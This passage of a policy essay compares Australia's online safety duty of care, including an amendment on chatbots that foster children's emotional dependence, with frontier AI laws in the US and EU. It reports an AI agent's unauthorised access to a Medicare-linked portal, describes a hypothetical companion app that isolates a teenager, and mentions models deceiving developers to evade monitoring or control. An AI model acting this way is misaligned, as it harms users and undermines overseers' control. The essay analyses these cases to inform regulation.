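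It is still uncertain whether a general duty of care would work better than codes. The minister can exempt services, and the draft placed the duty on whoever was responsible for an "online service". The download page for an open-weight model may count as one, but eSafety would have to show that the page itself posed a risk in Australia.

Some clear rules for models will disappear, because the draft repealed the codes and standards on the day the duty took effect. High impact AI services are now specifically required to test their models, check training data for abuse images and make their outputs recognisable as AI-generated. The general duty might require the same steps, but a company could argue that other measures were enough. The government said in May that existing codes and standards would serve as a baseline, so that protection did not fall. The simplest way to keep that promise would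 be to turn these requirements into binding rules under the new law before late 2027.

### The amendment on emotional dependence

The main change for AI came from Kate Chaney, an independent MP. In June, she had argued that the government's plans did not do enough about AI companions. She wanted ministers to consider extending Australia's ban on social media for under-16s to all chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy (Chaney, *Chaney slams government dithering on AI policy*, 2026).

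She got a narrower measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes the Guardian, her amendment covers chatbot material or conduct that meets two conditions: it imitates emotional closeness, and it promotes a child's reliance on the chatbot "in place of human relationships". The government supported the change after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of people who considered a chatbot their best friend.

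Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* makes clear that children can still use chatbots. As quoted, the amendment doesn't ban every affectionate reply, because both conditions have to be met. But it doesn't seem to be limited to apps sold as companions, so it could also cover a general assistant that acted like a jealous friend.

This differs significantly from the codes, where the test is whether a service can produce a prohibited type of material. "I missed you today" is not prohibited material, but hundreds of such messages could harm a child who is gradually withdrawing from other people.

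The draft already covered harm from conduct "whether or not engaged in or experienced by a user", which would include a chatbot's behaviour, and anything else that could seriously harm a child. Chaney's amendment was therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes it much harder for a company to claim that emotional dependence was not a foreseeable risk. China's rules for human-like chatbots already address emotional dependence, while the UK's new power over AI services probably can't because it is limited to illegal content and crime.

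### One teenager under both systems

Suppose a 15-year-old boy in Brisbane changes schools and starts talking to a companion app every evening. The app tells him it understands him better than his classmates do, and asks him to stay when he says goodnight. After four months he has stopped answering his old friends' messages. The app has never produced anything sexual or violent, or encouraged him to hurt himself.

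| | Codes and standards | Digital duty of care |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm count? | No, because there is no restricted material | Yes, if the app fostered dependence in place of human relationships |
| What must the company do in advance? | Assess the risk of prohibited material | Assess the risk of dependence and act on it |
| What can eSafety order? | Nothing about the app's manner towards the boy | Specific changes, under the September draft |
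| Can his family sue under the online safety law? | No | Yes, if the company breached its duty |

The codes don't help him, because they target what eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* calls "harmful and age-inappropriate content". eSafety could ask the company about emotional dependence in a transparency notice, but could not fine the company for a worrying answer.

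Under the duty of care, the company should have considered this risk before launch. It could have stopped the app from asking children to stay, built in breaks, or trained the model to encourage them to see friends. If it had done none of these, the draft would have let eSafety issue a "remedial direction" requiring specific action. That could presumably include retraining the model, which eSafety has lacked the power to order for this kind of harm.

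Winning a case would still be difficult, because the company could say that the boy was lonely before he downloaded the app and that the app comforted him. In Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026), Jeannie Paterson, an AI ethics expert at the University of Melbourne, says that companions tend to agree with users and encourage them, which can intensify troubling ideas. The app could plausibly have made things worse for the boy in this way, but Paterson's general point doesn't prove that it did.

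eSafety would do better to examine the product. It could look for hidden instructions telling the companion to discourage users from leaving, or for company experiments in which a clingier version kept children online longer. It could also run conversations with test accounts that pose as lonely teenagers. In May, the government said that a single harmful incident would not make a company liable, though frequent incidents could be evidence of a breach. The best evidence would therefore be a pattern across many children, together with records showing that the company knew about it.

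### Is the duty too vague?

A code is easier to enforce than a general duty when the right measure is obvious. If a pornographic chatbot has no age checks, eSafety can establish that quickly. Under a general duty, the company can argue about whether its alternative to age checks was appropriate. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* (Johnson and Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected to overly broad definitions and asked for "clear and workable" obligations. Senator Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, complained of "undefined concepts of harm", according to Information Age.

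The codes are less certain than this criticism implies, since a provider and eSafety can already disagree about whether a risk is "immaterial". eSafety can also publish guidelines on the duty, though following them may not be a complete defence. The review wanted to avoid "safe harbours" such as the one in the UK, where a company that follows Ofcom's codes counts as complying with its duties. A safe harbour gives companies certainty but little reason to deal with a danger the code leaves out.

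For AI, a general duty and fixed rules work best together. Fixed rules suit known problems with known remedies, such as checking training data for abuse images, while the general duty is better for problems like the boy's, where nobody yet knows which measures work.

### Will companies remove too much?

According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the government's infrastructure department accepts that some services may moderate content more strictly than it intends, but hopes that clear guidance will prevent this. David Brat, the US ambassador, predicted that vaguely defined harms and large fines would "push platforms to censor lawful speech" (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

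A cautious chatbot company could simply ban everyone under 18, as Character.AI did for its chats. That would protect children from becoming dependent on chatbots, but they would also lose harmless uses, and adults might have to prove their age.

Critics also object to the minister's power to add new kinds of harm. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* argued that the draft gave the minister too much control and did too little to protect journalism. The draft required the minister to consult eSafety first, and the government said in May that Parliament would be able to reject the rules. Even with these safeguards, a future minister could use the power against unpopular opinions. This risk is a stronger argument against broad powers over political content than against a rule on how companion apps treat children.

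### What the right to sue adds

Under the original plan, the boy's family could have complained but would have had no dedicated right to compensation. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said regulators' fines may not always be enough to change the largest companies, in a university media release quoted by So. Private lawsuits can also reveal internal records, as those against Character.AI have done in the United States.

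Johnson and Ambrose warn of frivolous lawsuits. Even weak claims cost money to defend, which matters more to a tiny company like Nomi than to OpenAI. The external complaints body could settle smaller disputes more cheaply. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) welcomes the law as a "significant step" towards holding technology companies accountable.

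The law may be repealed before anyone can tell whether a duty of care works better than codes. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it a "blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, ABC News reports. The duty begins in late 2027, so eSafety could have only months to use it before the election.

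## Which of these lessons carry over to frontier AI developers?

Laws for frontier developers deal with dangers that online safety regulators were not set up to handle, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The regulators' experience of getting information from companies and checking it is still useful, much more so than their experience of deciding what counts as harmful content. In November 2026, Australia announced that it would create a new regulator for frontier developers, separate from eSafety.

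### What frontier laws are meant to prevent

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a typical definition. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

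- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Of the risks the Act covers, only help with weapons mainly concerns what a model tells its user, and even there the Act excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form. Online safety law works differently, because instructions for suicide are just as dangerous to a child when another website also has them.

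eSafety could not have sent a removal notice in a recent Australian case, because there was no content to remove. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not tell the government until months later, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the impact on the systems was minor but called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable".

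### How the two kinds of law compare

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks.

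The table compares these laws with the online safety laws as of December 2026. It draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Australia's Online Safety Act | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | EU AI Act, most powerful models | California, New York and Illinois |
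|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use in Australia, and what the service can generate | Shared content, search or pornography, with links to the UK | 45 million monthly EU users | 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ training operations; many duties also require revenue over $500 million |
| Timing | While Australians can use the service | While people in the UK can use the service | From four months after designation | For models offered in the EU | At release, plus regular reports on internal use |
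| Information | Binding questions; risk assessments on request | Binding demands; tests that officials can watch | Binding demands; data for vetted researchers | Documents, access to models, independent evaluations | Published frameworks; confidential risk summaries |
| Incident reports | None aimed at model failures | None aimed at model failures | None aimed at model failures | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
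| Yearly audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation | Illinois only, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | A$54.6 million per contravention | £18 million or 10% of qualifying revenue | 6% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

(CSIS gives 15 days as the usual deadline in Illinois, but its analysis ended in June. Latham & Watkins, writing after the governor signed the law, give 72 hours.)

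California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require large developers to register from the same day, but its rules on frameworks and audits start a year later. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The American fines are tiny. A $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue for the imaginary developer with annual revenue of £15 billion, while the maximum under the AI Act would be £450 million. The state laws rely more on requiring developers to make public commitments. Brookings, another US think tank, notes that much of California's law turns what major companies already claim to do into a legal duty. New York can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but the developers decide what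 to promise in them.

The laws could still have effects well beyond the three states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based.

### Do compulsory questions reveal more than voluntary reports?

eSafety's notices to AI companion companies revealed that two of them had no safety staff, which neither had much reason to advertise. Frontier developers' voluntary reports have had gaps too. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. That July, no major developer published risk assessments for models it used internally, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

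New York's legislature cited inconsistent voluntary disclosure as a reason for the RAISE Act. Large developers will have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public won't see these summaries, and a summary can leave out a test that went badly. The European Commission can demand the underlying documents. It can fine a company simply for refusing, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

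But compulsory questions may reveal less about frontier developers than they did about the companion companies eSafety questioned. Leading developers already publish long safety reports with new models, and New York will accept these if they contain the required information. The most revealing answers may also be too dangerous to publish. A regulator should not publish exactly how a model helped its testers design a pathogen, whereas eSafety can safely tell parents that an app has no age checks.

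Questions also help only if the regulator knows what to ask. Nobody would have thought to ask OpenAI whether one of its agents had entered a Medicare portal, so incident reporting is more useful for such cases. But the RAISE Act might not have required OpenAI to report it. The Act's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unless the agent had done that, a minor intrusion that hurt nobody would probably not count.

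Australia plans a broader duty. A government review of the Medicare incident made 18 recommendations, including to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The government accepted them all, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A broad duty would catch more near misses, but the regulator could also receive too many reports of trivial errors unless the law sets a sensible threshold for reporting.

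### Do thresholds date as quickly as categories?

Online safety law divides services into types, and chatbots have not fitted them well. This is why the UK's Act covers the imaginary Harbour app but not the equally risky Lantern. Frontier laws avoid this problem because their scope depends on the model instead of the service.

Their main measure is the computing power used in training, but a fixed threshold will miss dangerous models if developers can get the same abilities with less computing power. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Its list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had prompted the White House to consider government reviews before release. However, Epoch relies on estimates and may not have had one for Mythos.

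The AI Act deals with this better, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below its threshold. The American revenue test creates another gap, because a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything could train an extremely capable model without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report critical incidents.

Computing-power thresholds have one big advantage over tests of what a model can do, because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins but may discover a dangerous ability only afterwards. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold. A sensible law would require developers above a computing-power threshold to test their models, and would base any further duties on the results.

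Regulators could also write fewer detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative US think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. Australia's experience with codes partly supports this, but firm requirements still make sense for known safeguards, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft.

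### Models that never reach the public

A duty that depends on public use starts too late for some frontier risks. Someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could carry out a cyberattack from inside the company. The Digital Services Act would not cover such a model because it has no users to count. China's approval process also exempts models that companies do not offer to the public.

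The American laws directly address risks from developers' internal use of their models. New York requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage these risks, including the risk of a model getting round the systems meant to oversee it. In California, large developers send summaries of such risks to the Office of Emergency Services, according to Sidley, a law firm. The EU's position is less clear, because the Commission's powers apply to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and a developer might use its strongest model for months without offering it to anyone.

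Online safety laws sensibly start with public use, because outsiders can see that a chatbot is available and can test it, but they cannot see what a company is running in its own data centre. A regulator that receives only the developer's summary may never learn what it omits. California and Illinois therefore protect employees who report serious dangers. According to CSIS, New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act. That was a mistake, because an employee may be the only person able to contradict the company's account of an unreleased model.

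Rules on internal use could also slow ordinary research if developers had to report every experiment. The state laws limit this burden by requiring periodic summaries instead, and New York lets a developer agree on a different schedule with the regulator.

### Who should test the models?

In a November 2026 statement marking ten years as eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant called for online safety regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. Telecompaper reports that she wanted more visibility into companies' results and their underlying systems and processes. Her own agency's work supports her argument, since eSafety had no independent way to confirm AI companion companies' claims about their filters. Ofcom's staff, by contrast, found a fault in X's age checks by using the site themselves.

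The EU has the strongest testing powers among the frontier laws. The European Commission's AI Office can have a model independently evaluated, with access to the model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue or intensify them after its new powers began.

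American officials depend on developers' cooperation. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. An executive order in June 2026 kept such testing voluntary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, had recommended "trust but verify". Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition.

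The EU's code calls for outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code, argues that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

Testing by officials has drawbacks too. Giving more people access to an unreleased model makes it easier to steal. Checking whether a model can really help someone make a biological weapon may require secret information and specialists who can earn far more at companies than in government. If a model passes, its developer may present the result as official approval, even though the testers looked only for dangers they already knew about.

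These are reasons for tight security and careful wording, but they don't justify relying on the company's account. A frontier regulator would also have far fewer companies to oversee than Ofcom, which has tens of thousands of providers to watch. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a few dozen good engineers could examine each of them closely.

### Have risk assessments and audits made platforms safer?

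Frontier AI laws borrow two methods from platform regulation, making companies assess their own risks and having outsiders check their work. There is little evidence that either has made platforms safer. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the Digital Services Act's assessments or audits on users. Such a study would be difficult because most of the largest platforms became subject to these duties at about the same time, leaving few similar platforms for comparison.

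The cases so far are discouraging. X's risk reports left out Grok, even though the Act also requires yearly audits. Ofcom's early findings showed no significant change in British children's exposure to harmful content. The methods may still work, but these cases don't justify assuming that they will work for frontier models.

Measuring success will be even harder for catastrophic risks. Researchers can count harmful images on a platform, but if ten years pass without an AI-assisted biological attack, nobody will know whether the audits prevented one. A better measure would be how many serious faults auditors found that the developer had missed, and how many the developer then fixed. New York's annual incident reports, due from 2028, could help, but they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

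Illinois will be the first real test of compulsory audits for frontier developers. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company, and the company must not make payment depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, as under the Digital Services Act. It must publish the report, with sensitive parts removed.

The audit's scope is a bigger weakness. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework. Suppose a framework allows release unless a model can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a weapon. The developer could then release a model that greatly helps a trained chemist make one and still pass its audit.

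Latham & Watkins also expect a shortage of qualified auditors. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or be too close to the companies.

### A new regulator or an existing one?

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australia's planned AI safety regulator on 10 November 2026. Its rules would require all frontier companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep those models secure during development and use, and report incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical oversight. According to White, Marles also wants closer cooperation with the country's cyber security agencies, which know far more than eSafety about attacks on computer systems.

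New York has put a specialist office inside an existing regulator, the Department of Financial Services, and frontier developers will pay its costs. The office has already opened registration, and the state's attorney general has created a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Narayan argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

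The EU has gone furthest in combining online safety and AI regulation. The Commission enforces both the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, and it had already used those duties to investigate Grok before its AI Act powers began, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes.

Extending an existing regulator's powers saves time. eSafety already has investigators, court rulings that confirm some of its powers, and secure ways to handle evidence. Australia's new body still needs a law, staff and premises, and developers will release many more models before it is ready.

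An online safety regulator would also bring its existing controversies to the oversight of frontier AI. *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, TikTok and Snap warned that Australia's duty of care bill would lead to censorship, which Inman Grant denied. If eSafety also inspected models for help with biological weapons, a fight over social media posts could weaken political support for those inspections. eSafety's remit has already grown from the cyberbullying of children to include terrorism, abuse of adults and AI companions. Each addition made sense, but an agency that keeps taking on new problems may handle none of them well.

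Child safety could easily crowd out catastrophic risk in a regulator's work. eSafety received more than 2,000 complaints about sexual extortion in the second half of 2025, according to AdNews (2026). These victims need help now, and no minister wants to explain why the regulator was working on a disaster that might never happen. The public won't complain about a model that nearly escaped its developer's control, because only the developer is likely to know about it.

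The Australian government's priorities followed this pattern. In July 2026, ministers announced measures to make AI work better for Australians, "including young people". Fraser (2026), writing for a research centre on automated decision-making, lists the duty of care, privacy, workplace safety, consumer risks and the government's use of automated decisions. None of these is mainly about weapons or loss of control. The government announced its frontier regulator only after the Medicare incident.

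Some scholars worry about the opposite kind of neglect. Commentary from the same research centre, ADM+S, described a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department as a good starting point but called for much more work on misinformation, deepfakes, unsafe health apps and threats to public security. A body devoted to catastrophic risks could leave those problems to agencies with less money and influence. It could also grow too close to the few companies it regulates, especially if its engineers expect to work for them later.

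A regulator needs its own remit and budget more than it needs its own building. New York's arrangement could work well if the office keeps enough engineers and the department does not reassign them. The law should also define the harms narrowly, as the RAISE Act does, so that the power to inspect models for dangerous abilities cannot be used to control the political content of their output.

Whichever body employs the specialists, they and the online safety regulator should have to share their findings with each other. If eSafety discovers a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards on child abuse images, the same trick may also bypass its safeguards on weapons.
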